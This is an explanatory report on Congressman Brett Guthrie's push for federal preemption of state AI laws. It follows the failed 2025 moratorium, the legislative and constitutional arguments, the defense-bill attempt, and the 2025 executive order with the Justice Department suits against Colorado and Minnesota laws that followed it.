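# Brett Guthrie and the push for a federal AI framework since July 2025

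## The failed moratorium and what preemption means

Brett Guthrie, a Republican congressman from Kentucky, has chaired the US House Energy and Commerce Committee since January 2025. The committee handles most of the House's technology and consumer protection bills. In May 2025 it approved a ten-year freeze on enforcing state laws about artificial intelligence. The Senate removed the freeze on July 1, 2025, and Guthrie said he would keep working for a national law that overrides state ones.

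A committee chairman's power is mostly over the agenda. He decides which subjects get a hearing, which bills get a markup (the session at which members amend a bill and vote on it), and when the markup happens. He has one vote, like any other member. He does not control the House floor schedule, which party leaders set, or the Senate's. *US House Committee Advances 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation* (Hendrix, 2025) reported that Guthrie released the text of the freeze on Sunday, May 11, 2025. He presided over the markup two days later. *House Commerce Passes AI Moratorium Text Despite Mounting State Opposition* (Privacy Daily, 2025) reported that he credited the language to Representative Jay Obernolte of California and members of the House AI task force.

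### Preemption, moratorium and framework

Preemption occurs when federal law overrides state law. The Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes this possible, but it requires an act of Congress or a federal rule issued under one. Congress can preempt state law expressly, by writing that no state may enforce laws of a certain type. A federal statute can also preempt state law without saying so, if the two conflict or if Congress intends to be the only regulator of a whole field.

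A moratorium on state AI laws is a ban on enforcing them for a fixed period, with no federal AI rules in their place. A federal framework is a national law that sets AI rules, and it may preempt state rules or leave them in force.

Since May 2024, a Utah law has required certain businesses to tell consumers that they are dealing with generative AI, and other businesses to disclose it when a consumer asks. Senator Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat and a leading opponent of the moratorium, listed the law in *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* among those the moratorium would stop.

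- Under a moratorium, Utah's law stays on the books but the state cannot enforce it, and the company has no federal duty to disclose either.
- Under a framework that preempts, Congress writes its own disclosure rule, perhaps a notice at the start of each chat. The company follows that rule in Utah and everywhere else, even if Utah's was stricter.
- Under a framework that does not preempt, the company owes the federal notice and whatever Utah asks on top. Utah's rule yields only if the company could not obey both.

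Commentators disagreed on whether the moratorium proposed in 2025 counted as preemption. Frazier and Thierer (2025), defending the idea in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, classed it as express preemption because a federal statute would forbid states to enforce their laws. Zweifel-Keegan, in *US House committee seeks moratorium on state AI rules*, distinguished the two, arguing that preemption in the usual sense commits the federal government to a policy of its own, while a moratorium looked like the fallback for a Congress that did not have one. The disagreement is partly about terminology. A moratorium displaces state law while it lasts, but it lacks the federal rule that states and consumers would ordinarily get in exchange. Most of the fight in 2025 was about the absence of that rule.

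### The House text

Section 43201 of the bill began by giving the Department of Commerce $500 million to modernize federal computer systems with commercial AI. The moratorium, in subsection (c), would have barred states, cities and counties for ten years from enforcing any law or regulation "regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The third category was the broadest and would seem to cover ordinary credit scoring. The U.S. House of Representatives' *H.R. 1* defined it as any process derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or AI that issues a score, classification or recommendation "to materially influence or replace human decision making".

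A "rule of construction" then let states enforce some laws. It covered a law whose primary purpose and effect is to remove obstacles to AI or to streamline permits and procurement. Such a law could put no substantive requirement on AI unless federal law imposes it or a general law applies it equally to comparable systems without AI. It also could charge no fee or bond unless the charge is reasonable, cost-based and the same for AI and those comparable systems.

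Frazier and Thierer treated these as separate exceptions, so that a general statute against deceptive practices would still bind AI companies. Zweifel-Keegan, who noted that the double negatives were hard to parse, reached much the same conclusion. But the drafters joined the three conditions with "and". Read literally, the text required a law to meet all three, and a state consumer protection act would fail because no state passed one to speed up AI. A court might still have adopted the milder reading, by holding that a general statute does not "regulate" AI or by presuming that Congress does not displace traditional state powers unless it clearly means to, but the states would have had to litigate to find out.

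Laws that single out AI were at risk under any interpretation of the moratorium. Zweifel-Keegan's example was the Colorado AI Act, which requires developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. Most of the 19 comprehensive state privacy laws would also have lost their provisions on automated decisions while keeping the rest. Cantwell counted 17 states, including Guthrie's Kentucky, that let consumers opt out of automated profiling.

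Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a Washington think tank, had proposed a "learning period" moratorium in May 2024, modeled on the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, adopted both the phrase and the precedent at a hearing on May 8, 2025. He described the 1998 law as a ten-year moratorium, but its initial term was three years, as Zweifel-Keegan pointed out. The comparison is also weak because the 1998 law barred new taxes on internet access and online sales, which are interstate commerce almost by definition, while a state rule on how a landlord or an employer uses software is much less clearly interstate commerce.

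At the markup on May 13 and 14, Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the senior Democrat on the committee, offered an amendment to remove the moratorium. It failed by 24 votes to 29, and the committee then advanced the part of the bill containing the moratorium by 29 to 24, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Full Committee Markup* (2025). Guthrie told members, "We know we have to have a national standard." He said Congress had to do its own bipartisan work on AI and conceded that it had not yet done so. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, argued that because Congress had enacted none of the bipartisan task force's proposals, the moratorium would only make further inaction more certain.

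The House passed the whole bill on May 22 by 215 to 214. IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, reported two changes to the moratorium before the vote. It now covered laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI in interstate commerce, and it exempted any provision that carries a criminal penalty. A committee spokesperson said the changes followed talks with consumer protection groups and would protect enforcement against child sexual abuse material. The vote is poor evidence of support for the moratorium, because the bill's tax and spending provisions drew far more attention.

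### Why reconciliation shaped the text

That package was a reconciliation bill. Reconciliation is a budget procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill by simple majority if its provisions concern spending or revenue. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to end debate, but a reconciliation bill has a 20-hour debate limit, so opponents can't block it by prolonging debate (Congressional Research Service, *The Reconciliation Process*, 2025). Republicans held 53 seats, which made reconciliation attractive for a measure that nearly every Democrat opposed.

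Reconciliation bills are subject to the Byrd rule, which lets any senator object to "extraneous" matter. Two of its six tests mattered here. A provision is extraneous if it changes neither federal spending nor revenue, unless it is a term or condition on which the government pays out or collects money. It is also extraneous if its budget effect is "merely incidental" to some other purpose. If the chair upholds an objection, the provision is removed and the rest of the bill proceeds. Keeping the provision takes 60 votes instead of the simple majority that reconciliation normally requires.

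These tests largely explain why Congress was debating a moratorium and not a framework. A federal rule that chatbots must identify themselves, or a safety standard for AI developers, spends no money and raises almost none, so it would have had little chance of passing the first test. A reconciliation bill could include a ban on state rules if the drafters tied it to some federal spending, but it could hardly include the national standard Guthrie said was needed. That standard would have had to come in a later bill.

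The House had attached the ban to the $500 million for Commerce. The implied argument was that a "patchwork" of differing state AI laws, as supporters called it, would slow the spread of the commercial AI that the department was going to buy. Zweifel-Keegan expected critics to find this contrived, and it looks weak under the test in the Congressional Research Service's *The Senate's Byrd Rule* (2025), by which a condition is genuine if removing it would change the projected spending. Commerce would still spend its $500 million without the moratorium. The Byrd rule does not apply in the House, so the text could pass there, but Cruz had to rewrite it for the Senate.

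### The Senate version and the broadband money

Cruz's committee published its version on June 5. It turned the flat ban into a condition on money from the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment (BEAD) program, a $42.5 billion federal fund for broadband in the states. To qualify, a state would have to leave its AI laws unenforced for ten years. Eligibility criteria are a standard example of a term or condition of spending, and the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, concluded that the proposal complied with the Byrd rule, according to the law firm blog Inside Privacy.

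The amount of money a state would put at risk remained in dispute. The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) described the narrowed version as applying to states that sought a share of $500 million in new funding. Cantwell maintained in late June that the revised language still put the whole fund, some $42 billion, at risk. The Center for American Progress (2025), a liberal think tank that opposed the moratorium, later argued that vague drafting had made the provision broader than Cruz's team publicly claimed, and that reworking the text to fit reconciliation had contributed to its defeat.

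The second claim holds up fairly well. The parliamentarian had cleared the moratorium under the Byrd rule, but the broadband condition that satisfied the rule gave senators a new reason to object. Republican complaints in Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025) included the new one that the pause put popular internet grants at risk and the older one that their states had AI laws worth keeping. By then, 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general and legislators from all 50 states had publicly opposed the measure.

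### The compromise and the vote

Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, had objected to the moratorium from the start. Her state had passed the ELVIS Act in 2024 to protect performers' voices from AI imitation, and Cantwell's summary listed it among the laws at risk. In May Blackburn said there could be no moratorium until Congress passed something "federally preemptive." But at the end of June she reached an agreement with Cruz. According to Axios, it shortened the moratorium from ten years to five and exempted state laws on children's online safety and on the use of a person's name, image and likeness. The moratorium was still tied to broadband money.

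Opponents doubted that the exemptions would hold. The compromise still barred states from burdening the use of AI, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, warned that this concept could invite a flood of lawsuits and a different kind of patchwork. Cantwell called the deal "Section 230 on steroids", referring to the federal provision that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post.

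Blackburn withdrew within a day, according to Andrews in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*. "This body has proven it cannot legislate on emerging technology," she told the Senate, listing bills on privacy and digital replicas that Congress had failed to pass while the states acted. She and Cantwell offered an amendment to strike the moratorium. The Senate adopted it at 4:24 a.m. on July 1, by 99 votes to 1, according to its floor log (U.S. Senate, 2025). Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote against. The Senate passed the rest of the bill about eight hours later, 51 to 50.

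The vote margin overstates the opposition to preemption. Cruz himself voted to remove the provision after the deal collapsed, though he had told the Senate that President Trump called the compromise "a terrific agreement". Blackburn objected that Congress had no law of its own to replace the states' laws, which is an objection to the timing of preemption as much as to preemption itself. Cantwell said after the vote that the Senate could now work on a national framework, though she wanted one that protected consumers.

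The vote defeated one version of the moratorium in one bill, and states remained free to enforce their AI laws. Whether Congress should preempt those laws, and what it should offer in return, remained unresolved. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) saw the closest precedent in data privacy, where disagreement over preemption had blocked recent attempts at a federal law. A framework with substantive rules would also have to go through the Senate as an ordinary bill, and the 53 Republicans would need at least seven more votes to end debate.

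## Guthrie's case for a national standard after the Senate vote

The Senate's 99 to 1 vote surprised Guthrie, who had supported the five-year compromise between Cruz and Blackburn. In early July 2025 he told reporters that he still wanted a national AI policy and that a temporary freeze on state rules would give Congress time to pass a federal standard within two years, according to Radio Ink's *Guthrie Vows to Revive AI Law Freeze Despite Senate Rejection*. Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Now* quotes him as saying, "We're still gonna work it," and adding that he hoped for "state preemption in the end." He did not make clear how or when he would try again.

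On June 11, before the Senate vote, Guthrie said of the ten-year AI regulatory ban that "we didn't socialize it" among fellow Republicans as much as he would have liked, Mueller (2025) reported in *Top Republican casts doubt on future of megabill's 10-year AI regulatory ban*. Guthrie, who was speaking at an event in Washington, predicted that the Senate would shorten the ban. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, had already said that she voted for the House bill without fully digesting the ban and would have opposed the bill had she known.

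By September, Guthrie was giving a different reason for the moratorium's failure. *US AI legislation needs to complement state moratorium, Rep. Guthrie says* (Hughes, 2025) reports that on September 18 he said Congress had failed to pass it because it came with no plan. He presumably meant a plan for federal rules. If so, he was conceding much of what opponents had argued in the spring. He had answered the same criticism at a Media Institute lunch on June 24 by promising that "We're not going to substitute something with nothing," which would have required another bill.

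Guthrie gave most of his reasoning in his remarks at the lunch, which Broadband Breakfast covered in *Guthrie Promotes National AI Standard, Supports Moratorium* (2025). He did not set it out formally, but it can be summarized as four premises: differing state laws burden companies, AI is interstate commerce and so a matter for Congress, the burden weakens the United States against China, and a pause would give Congress time to act.

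### The burden of differing state laws

Broadcasters, for example, face different state rules on AI in political ads. New York requires an audible disclosure on political ads with AI-generated content, which radio stations must verify and label. In Texas, California, Wisconsin, Minnesota and New Jersey, a station must spot political material in which AI imitates someone's voice without permission, and may have to refuse to air it. Radio Ink wrote that the risk was greatest for groups that own stations in several states, since radio may carry hundreds of political ads in an election cycle.

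Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the same complaint to Cruz in May 2025, saying it was hard to imagine complying with "50 different sets of regulation", according to PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*. The Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation ban left out of Trump agenda law* reported that supporters of the moratorium also argued that differing state laws favor the largest technology companies, because new competitors lack the resources to comply everywhere.

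Peter Salib, a law professor who advises the Center for AI Safety, told S&P Global (2025) that one set of laws would be better than 50, but "that's not what the moratorium was offering." Other opponents defended having different state laws. In *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win for Children*, Blackburn (2025) argued that states can respond quickly to new problems, and that Congress can later pick the best of their approaches for a national standard.

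Thierer answered that state experiments stop working as experiments when one or two large states in effect set the rules for the whole country. In his testimony for the hearing *AI at a Crossroads*, he counted more than 1,000 AI bills pending nationwide, including almost 50 in California and over 130 in New York. Pending bills overstate the burden, since legislatures drop most of what their members introduce. Axios' *New push for national AI rules likely after state ban fails* (2025) reported that more than 20 states had passed AI legislation.

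Thierer's answer also changes the complaint. If companies everywhere follow California's rules because those are the strictest, they are complying with one standard, and much of the cost of the patchwork disappears. Critics can still fairly object that California is writing rules for people who can't vote there, which is an argument for a national standard. They can also object that the rules are too strict, but that is an argument for a lenient standard, and members of Congress who want a single standard may still disagree about how lenient it should be.

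### Interstate commerce and the states' powers

Guthrie argued on June 24 that AI regulation falls to his committee through the Commerce Clause, the part of Article I of the Constitution that lets Congress regulate trade among the states. The clause clearly covers a chatbot that a California company sells online to users in every state. But it does not by itself stop states from regulating that chatbot, so Guthrie needs a statute to do that. His argument shows that Congress may take over AI regulation but leaves open whether it should.

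State legislators from Maryland, Virginia and five other states objected in a letter that the moratorium probably conflicted with the Tenth Amendment (IAPP, *Proposed federal moratorium on US state-level AI regulation passes House committee*). The amendment reserves to the states the powers that the Constitution does not give to the federal government, so it is a weak defense against a law that really does rest on the Commerce Clause. The political objection is stronger. Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, saw the moratorium debate as evidence of a persistent pressure to centralize authority, and the National Conference of State Legislatures wrote that its members needed flexibility to deal with matters such as fraud, privacy and public safety.

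State attorneys general worried about enforcement, and 40 of them made a case to Congress. Obernolte called part of it "spurious" in Privacy Daily's *House Republican: AI Moratorium Doesn't Block Consumer Protection Claims*, because he read the text as sparing general consumer protection laws. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, a research organization, testified at a House hearing in May 2025 that traditional consumer law can't address every harm specific to AI. If so, the states would have lost some enforcement power even on Obernolte's reading.

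Some of the attorneys general did not object to a federal standard. Jonathan Skrmetti, Tennessee's Republican attorney general, called the prospect of a ten-year lockout "really, genuinely scary" in Michigan Public's *Trump wants a deadlocked Congress to move on AI* (2026), but considered the framework the White House proposed in March 2026 a move in the right direction. Colorado's Democratic attorney general urged Congress, in *Attorney General Phil Weiser letter to Congress*, to reject a blanket moratorium and write a "thoughtful, principled framework". He recalled his 2019 view that the best privacy law would be a comprehensive federal one that, like the Dodd-Frank financial law, authorizes state attorneys general to protect consumers.

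Under Weiser's model, Congress could set one national rule and let the 50 state attorneys general enforce it. Companies would have a single text to learn, though courts in different states might read it differently. Consumers would not depend on a federal agency's budget or priorities. This would answer much of the attorneys general's objection without giving up Guthrie's premise.

### Competition with China

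China is central to Guthrie's case. "It's either going to be us or it's going to be China," he told the Media Institute. He makes the argument most fully in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Chairman Guthrie Delivers Opening Statement at Full Committee Hearing on AI*, from April 9, 2025. A talk by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt had inspired the hearing. Guthrie compared the stakes to the dollar's place as the world's reserve currency. He said America had the brain power and the capital but needed energy and "the correct regulatory framework".

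Guthrie used Europe as his example of what to avoid. Its economy was about the size of America's in 2008, and he had read that America's was now about 80% larger. The comparison is weak evidence about AI rules because the European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, too late to explain a gap that opened over the preceding 15 years. Part of the gap also reflects the euro's fall against the dollar.

Europe also fits poorly into an argument against a patchwork of laws, because the AI Act is one law for the whole union. Sean Heather of the US Chamber of Commerce told a House subcommittee in May 2025 that Europe would never allow its member states to regulate AI individually. At the same hearing, Thierer cited figures showing that European businesses spend about 40% of their IT budgets on regulatory compliance and that two-thirds of them do not understand their obligations under the act. If those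 figures are right, companies can struggle badly under a uniform law, and the content of the rules may matter more to competitiveness than how many sets of rules there are.

In his April statement, Guthrie did not estimate how much state laws slow American developers, and he allowed that the country "may win anyway". Supporters reply that the timing makes the risk unacceptable. Frazier and Thierer warned that state bills could undermine American AI at a critical moment in the competition. Supporters can also point to a June 2025 poll by Morning Consult and TechNet, an industry association, in which most Americans favored a national standard and thought a patchwork of state laws would make it harder to compete with China. The poll shows that the argument is popular, but not that state laws have reduced the country's lead. Axios reported the poll alongside an April study by Pew, which found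 the public worried that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI.

Guthrie's argument about stability is stronger. He said in April that investors had told him it is hard to commit money when the rules change every two to four years. This supports a lasting law passed with votes from both parties, but it does little to support a temporary freeze passed by one party, which a new majority could repeal before it expired. Guthrie made the same point about energy permits on June 11, when he warned that a reform without bipartisan support "gets undone" two years later.

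### Time for Congress to act

Guthrie said on June 11 that he wanted the moratorium to provide "enough time for us to get a bill that has federal standards". On June 24 he accepted that it might not last ten years and said it needed to last only until his committee had created a standard. If that takes two years, as he claimed in July, his argument supports a much shorter moratorium than either version he backed.

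Congress can also legislate without freezing state AI laws, as IAPP pointed out after the vote, and the House task force had already given it a list of AI priorities. In her objection, Blackburn wrote on July 7 that the states "have every right" to protect their residents until Congress passes preemptive laws on children's online safety, digital replicas and privacy. Giovanni Capriglione, a Republican in the Texas legislature, said Congress was "still quite a ways away" from a law that would protect his constituents, according to IAPP's *How proposed AI enforcement moratorium cuts into US state-level powers*.

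Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, agreed with Guthrie that a patchwork is bad for business and consumers. But she opposed the moratorium, arguing that it would give Congress even less incentive to write an AI law.

Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, by contrast saw the moratorium as a "hand-forcing mechanism" that would make Congress adopt federal rules, and he apparently preferred a shorter one ending with President Trump's term. Jared Polis, the Democratic governor who had signed the Colorado AI Act, supported a federal moratorium to give Congress "a chance to figure this out", according to his spokesman.

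Which side is right depends on who is worse off while Congress does nothing. A long freeze leaves consumers without the protection of state AI laws and gives companies the relief they wanted, so companies have little reason to accept a federal law that imposes duties on them. Without a freeze, every new state law gives companies another reason to seek a federal one. Young's mechanism could work if the freeze were short, because companies would face the return of state rules on a known date, but a ten-year freeze puts that date five House elections away.

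Pressure from the states has not been enough on its own to get Congress to act. States had been passing privacy laws for years without Congress passing one. By the summer of 2026, with state AI laws still in force, no federal AI framework had advanced out of committee in either chamber, according to The Center Square, a news service. But this is weak evidence about whether a freeze would have worked better.

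### Obernolte's two lanes

Obernolte, who had co-chaired the House AI task force and whom Guthrie credited with the moratorium's text, has also described what should follow it. At a House hearing in January 2026, he said there should be a "federal lane" and a "state lane", and that the federal government "needs to go first", according to Roll Call's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics*. Congress would define which AI questions are interstate commerce and reserve those for federal regulation, and states would be free to make their own rules on the rest.

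Guthrie described the federal role at an industry conference in February. Existing agencies would regulate AI within their own sectors, he said, because the same model can be unacceptably risky in a pacemaker and harmless in a video game. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department office that evaluates advanced AI models, would build a "regulatory toolbox" for those agencies, according to MeriTalk, a government technology news site.

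Federal and state authority over AI are hard to separate because courts read "interstate commerce" so broadly that it covers nearly any product sold nationally, including a chatbot for children or a program that screens job applicants. Congress would therefore have to decide subject by subject what to leave to the states. Route Fifty's *AI moratorium was never a 'long-term solution,' lawmaker says* (2026) reports that Obernolte thought members of both parties agreed with his general approach but might differ over the exemptions.

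At the same conference, Guthrie called the moratorium "a messaging amendment", the congressional term for a proposal that members offer to make a point without expecting it to pass. He said its sponsors never expected to get it out of committee, and that he was "flabbergasted" when the House passed it. He said the intended message was that the federal government should set the boundaries before states regulate.

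This is hard to reconcile with the events of 2025. The committee's Republicans voted to keep the moratorium, and Guthrie defended it as policy. In May he said it would protect the $500 million federal AI project from state laws "that can jeopardize our technological leadership". In June he said it had been in the package from the beginning and should not have surprised anyone. Obernolte himself argued for it on the merits, telling Privacy Daily in May that Republicans had a "pretty straightforward case" for the provision's link to the budget. Obernolte may well have doubted that it would survive, but Guthrie was trying to enact it.

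Obernolte and Guthrie are closer on the next step. Obernolte said in February that he hoped to skip a moratorium and pass preemption together with federal rules "in the same piece of legislation". Guthrie's remark of September 2025 about the missing plan suggests a similar view. Such a bill would partly meet Blackburn's objection, since states would give up their rules only in exchange for federal ones.

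### The harms Guthrie has addressed

Guthrie's comments on harm from AI are mostly about children, vulnerable adults and privacy. On September 11, he and Pallone supported a Federal Trade Commission inquiry into companion chatbots in a joint statement, the House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats' *Chairman Guthrie and Ranking Member Pallone Applaud FTC Decision* (2025), and said they were "alarmed" by incidents involving minors and chatbots. At a November 18 hearing, recorded in Rev's *Chatbot Congressional Hearing*, he described the suicides of two teenagers who had confided in chatbots, and the case of a man who killed his mother and himself after long chatbot conversations that may have worsened his delusions. He also warned that chatbots, unlike doctors, are not necessarily bound to keep what users tell them confidential.

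Pallone spoke next and cited these harms in arguing against preemption. He said Congress had no reason to stop states from regulating them when it had not yet passed a similar law itself.

None of these statements mentions catastrophic risk, such as an AI system that helps someone cause mass casualties or that escapes human control. The danger Guthrie described in April 2025 was a Chinese victory, and in a March 2026 joint statement he and other House leaders again spoke of beating China. The one indirect sign of a wider view came on July 1, 2026, when he said that a recent bipartisan House proposal could be a good starting point for a framework, according to Whitford (2026), in *US Rep. Guthrie says 'don't count out' AI regulatory framework this year*. He probably meant the draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June, which would require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic"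 risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

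## The defense bill and the executive order of late 2025

After the Senate vote of July 2025, supporters of preemption could either write a full framework and seek Democratic votes for it in the Senate or attach a short provision to a bill that Congress would pass anyway. In November 2025, House Republican leaders tried to attach such a provision to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense policy bill. When that failed, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to act against state AI laws.

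### The attempt on the defense bill

Congress has passed an NDAA every year since the early 1960s, and few members want to vote against the armed forces' pay and equipment. The bill therefore attracts measures that might fail alone. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) notes that lawmakers commonly add seemingly unrelated legislation to it. Negotiators for the House and Senate Armed Services Committees settle the final text, and each chamber normally votes on the whole package without amending it. A ban on state AI laws added at that stage would probably have avoided a separate vote like the one it lost 99 to 1 in July. The Byrd rule does not apply to the defense bill, so the drafters would not have needed to tie the ban to broadband money.

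The tactic can fail because leaders also need the bill to pass, so they drop a provision that would lose more votes than it gains. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, quickly called the AI provision "a poison pill".

Steve Scalise of Louisiana, the House majority leader, told Punchbowl News on November 17 that House Republican leaders were seeking support for the language. The next evening, Trump used his social media platform to demand "one Federal Standard instead of a patchwork of 50 State Regulatory Regimes." He wrote, "Put it in the NDAA, or pass a separate Bill."

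Trump was asking for a standard, but Quinlan described Scalise's proposal as another ban on enforcing state laws, which would make it a moratorium. The leaders had published no text, so outsiders could not check this description. Two weeks later, Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025) still called the wording unclear. Senators who had asked in July what would replace the state laws had no new answer.

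A coalition of technology companies lobbied for the provision with the support of the White House's AI chief, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). Democrats and several Republican lawmakers and governors opposed it. Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference's Center for Civil Rights and Technology, an advocacy group, told Quinlan that the ban had nothing to do with defense. He also pointed out that neither Senate Majority Leader John Thune nor House Speaker Mike Johnson had done much to promote it. On December 2 Scalise conceded that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for the measure and said Republicans were looking at others.

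Scalise was responsible for this attempt. Broadband Breakfast's account of its collapse mentions Scalise, Trump and Cruz but not Guthrie. The Armed Services Committees controlled the negotiations, so Guthrie's power over his own committee's agenda gave him no direct control over the bill. He shared Scalise's aim, but that does not show that he led or drafted the proposal.

### What an executive order can do

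The White House had been preparing an alternative. A draft executive order that circulated in November already called for a litigation task force and limits on funding for states with "onerous" AI laws. Trump signed the final version, Executive Order 14365, on December 11.

Route Fifty's *Trump signs order targeting ‘cumbersome’ state AI regulation* (2025) described the aim as preempting state AI rules, but an executive order cannot do that by itself because it only instructs federal agencies. Preemption requires Congress or an agency acting with authority from Congress. JD Supra's *Inside the DOJ’s New AI Litigation Task Force* contrasts the order with the Airline Deregulation Act and the Clean Air Act, in which Congress itself limited what states could do. Trump had only the powers of the executive branch, so he had to rely on lawsuits, conditions on grants, and agency rules.

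He acknowledged the limit in the order's first section. According to the official text in the Federal Register, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the administration "must act with the Congress" to obtain a "minimally burdensome national standard". Until then, it would check the "most onerous and excessive" state laws. The order left Congress to write the national law that Guthrie wanted.

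### The litigation task force

Section 3 of the executive order gave the attorney general 30 days to set up the AI Litigation Task Force, whose only job is to challenge state laws that conflict with the administration's AI policy. The attorney general did so on January 9, 2026, in a Justice Department memo titled *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026). Members come from several parts of the department, including the Civil Division and the office that argues the government's cases in the Supreme Court.

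The order suggests arguing that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce or that existing federal regulations preempt it. It also allows any other ground on which the attorney general believes a state law is illegal. LawAI, a legal research group, read the commerce argument as referring to the dormant Commerce Clause. Under this doctrine, courts can strike down a state law that discriminates against out-of-state business or burdens it too heavily, even if Congress has passed no law on the subject.

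The interstate commerce and preemption arguments both face difficulties. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all the affected farms were in other states. The same reasoning could protect a state AI law that treats local and outside developers alike. The preemption argument depends on a federal regulation that conflicts with the state law, and the federal government has few regulations written for AI.

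In its first major case, the Justice Department used neither. Elon Musk's company xAI had sued to block the Colorado AI Act, the only state law Trump had singled out in the order. On April 24, 2026, the Justice Department moved to join the suit, arguing that the act violates the Fourteenth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. It said Colorado was requiring companies to prevent unintentional differences in how their products affect people of different races or sexes, while excusing some discrimination meant to promote diversity. *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (Cooper, Weaver and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the theory as a claim that the state both compels discrimination and permits it.

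The claim about compulsion is ambitious. Federal employment law has long held employers liable for some practices that have unequal effects, even when they did not intend to discriminate, and the Supreme Court has never held that rule unconstitutional. The department's objection to the diversity exemption is narrower, and a court could accept it without invalidating the rest of the act.

Enforcement of Colorado's law was paused even though no judge had found the law unconstitutional. The Justice Department, xAI and Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, jointly asked the court to suspend the case's deadlines. On April 27 a magistrate judge put enforcement on hold until two weeks after a ruling on an injunction that xAI had not yet requested, as Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reported. Colorado then changed the law itself. By July,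 when Sequeira (2026) wrote about the regulations in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, the state had already repealed them.

Federal pressure may have hastened the change, but Colorado's governor was already a reluctant defender of the law. Jared Polis, who signed the original act, had supported a federal moratorium in 2025. It is also uncertain how much of the case can be attributed to the executive order. Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reports that the department did not respond when asked whether the suit was part of the task force's work. In June, the Associated Press story *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026), carried by ABC News, reported no indication from the White House that it had enforced the order by going to court. The two accounts are consistent if joining a company's suit does not count as bringing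 one.

Minnesota's legislature voted 197 to 1 to ban AI "nudification" tools, which turn pictures of real people into nude images. xAI sued on July 27, days before the ban took effect. On August 18 the Justice Department filed a statement of interest, which gives the government's view without making it a party to the case. The department argued that Minnesota's law goes further than federal law but took no position on whether the court should block it, according to The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota’s nudify ban*.

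In early September, MPR News' *Judge lets Minnesota enforce anti-nudification app law over xAI objection* (2026) reported that Judge Donovan Frank had refused to block the law while the case proceeds. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office celebrated the ruling in *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026). Frank noted that xAI did not dispute the state's interest in curbing such images. He also held the company's delay against it, reasoning that a firm that feared irreparable harm would not have waited almost three months to sue. His reasoning leaves the larger constitutional questions for later in the case.

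In November 2026 the department formed another AI task force. Dille (2026), in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*, reported that it would coordinate criminal and civil enforcement involving AI.

### The Commerce Department's list

Section 4 required the secretary of commerce to publish an evaluation of state AI laws within 90 days, by March 11, 2026. The evaluation had to identify "onerous" laws that conflict with federal policy and refer suitable ones to the task force. At a minimum, it had to cover laws that require AI models to "alter their truthful outputs" and laws that force companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution. The secretary could also name state laws that help innovation.

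The order does not define "onerous", which leaves the department wide discretion. The list would have no legal force against a state. A judge would still have to decide whether a listed law was valid, even if the department had concluded that a disclosure rule violates free speech. But other parts of the order depend on the list, including the broadband penalty and the timetable for a federal disclosure rule.

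JD Supra went further and said the task force needed a referral from Commerce before it could sue. But the order lets the task force challenge state laws "including, if appropriate," those on the list, so the attorney general does not have to wait for a referral. In late April, six weeks after the deadline, Axios still described the evaluation as something Commerce "was due" to publish. By then, the Justice Department had already entered the Colorado case.

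### Broadband money and other grants

The broadband penalty revived an idea from Cruz's bill. The networks states planned under the BEAD program cost less than expected, partly because the administration had pressed states to cut costs. That left about $21 billion, roughly half the fund, for purposes other than building networks. Section 5 required Commerce to issue a policy notice by March 11 that would make states with listed AI laws ineligible for these "non-deployment" funds, "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law."

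That qualification matters because Congress controls federal spending. An agency may attach a condition to a grant only if a statute lets it, and under the Supreme Court's 1987 decision in *South Dakota v. Dole*, the condition must be clear and related to the program's purpose. The broadband statute lets states spend leftover money on things like mapping, wiring for apartment buildings, and programs that help people get online, but it does not mention AI laws. Congress had also considered a similar condition in 2025, and the Senate had removed it almost unanimously, which makes it harder to argue that Congress had already authorized one.

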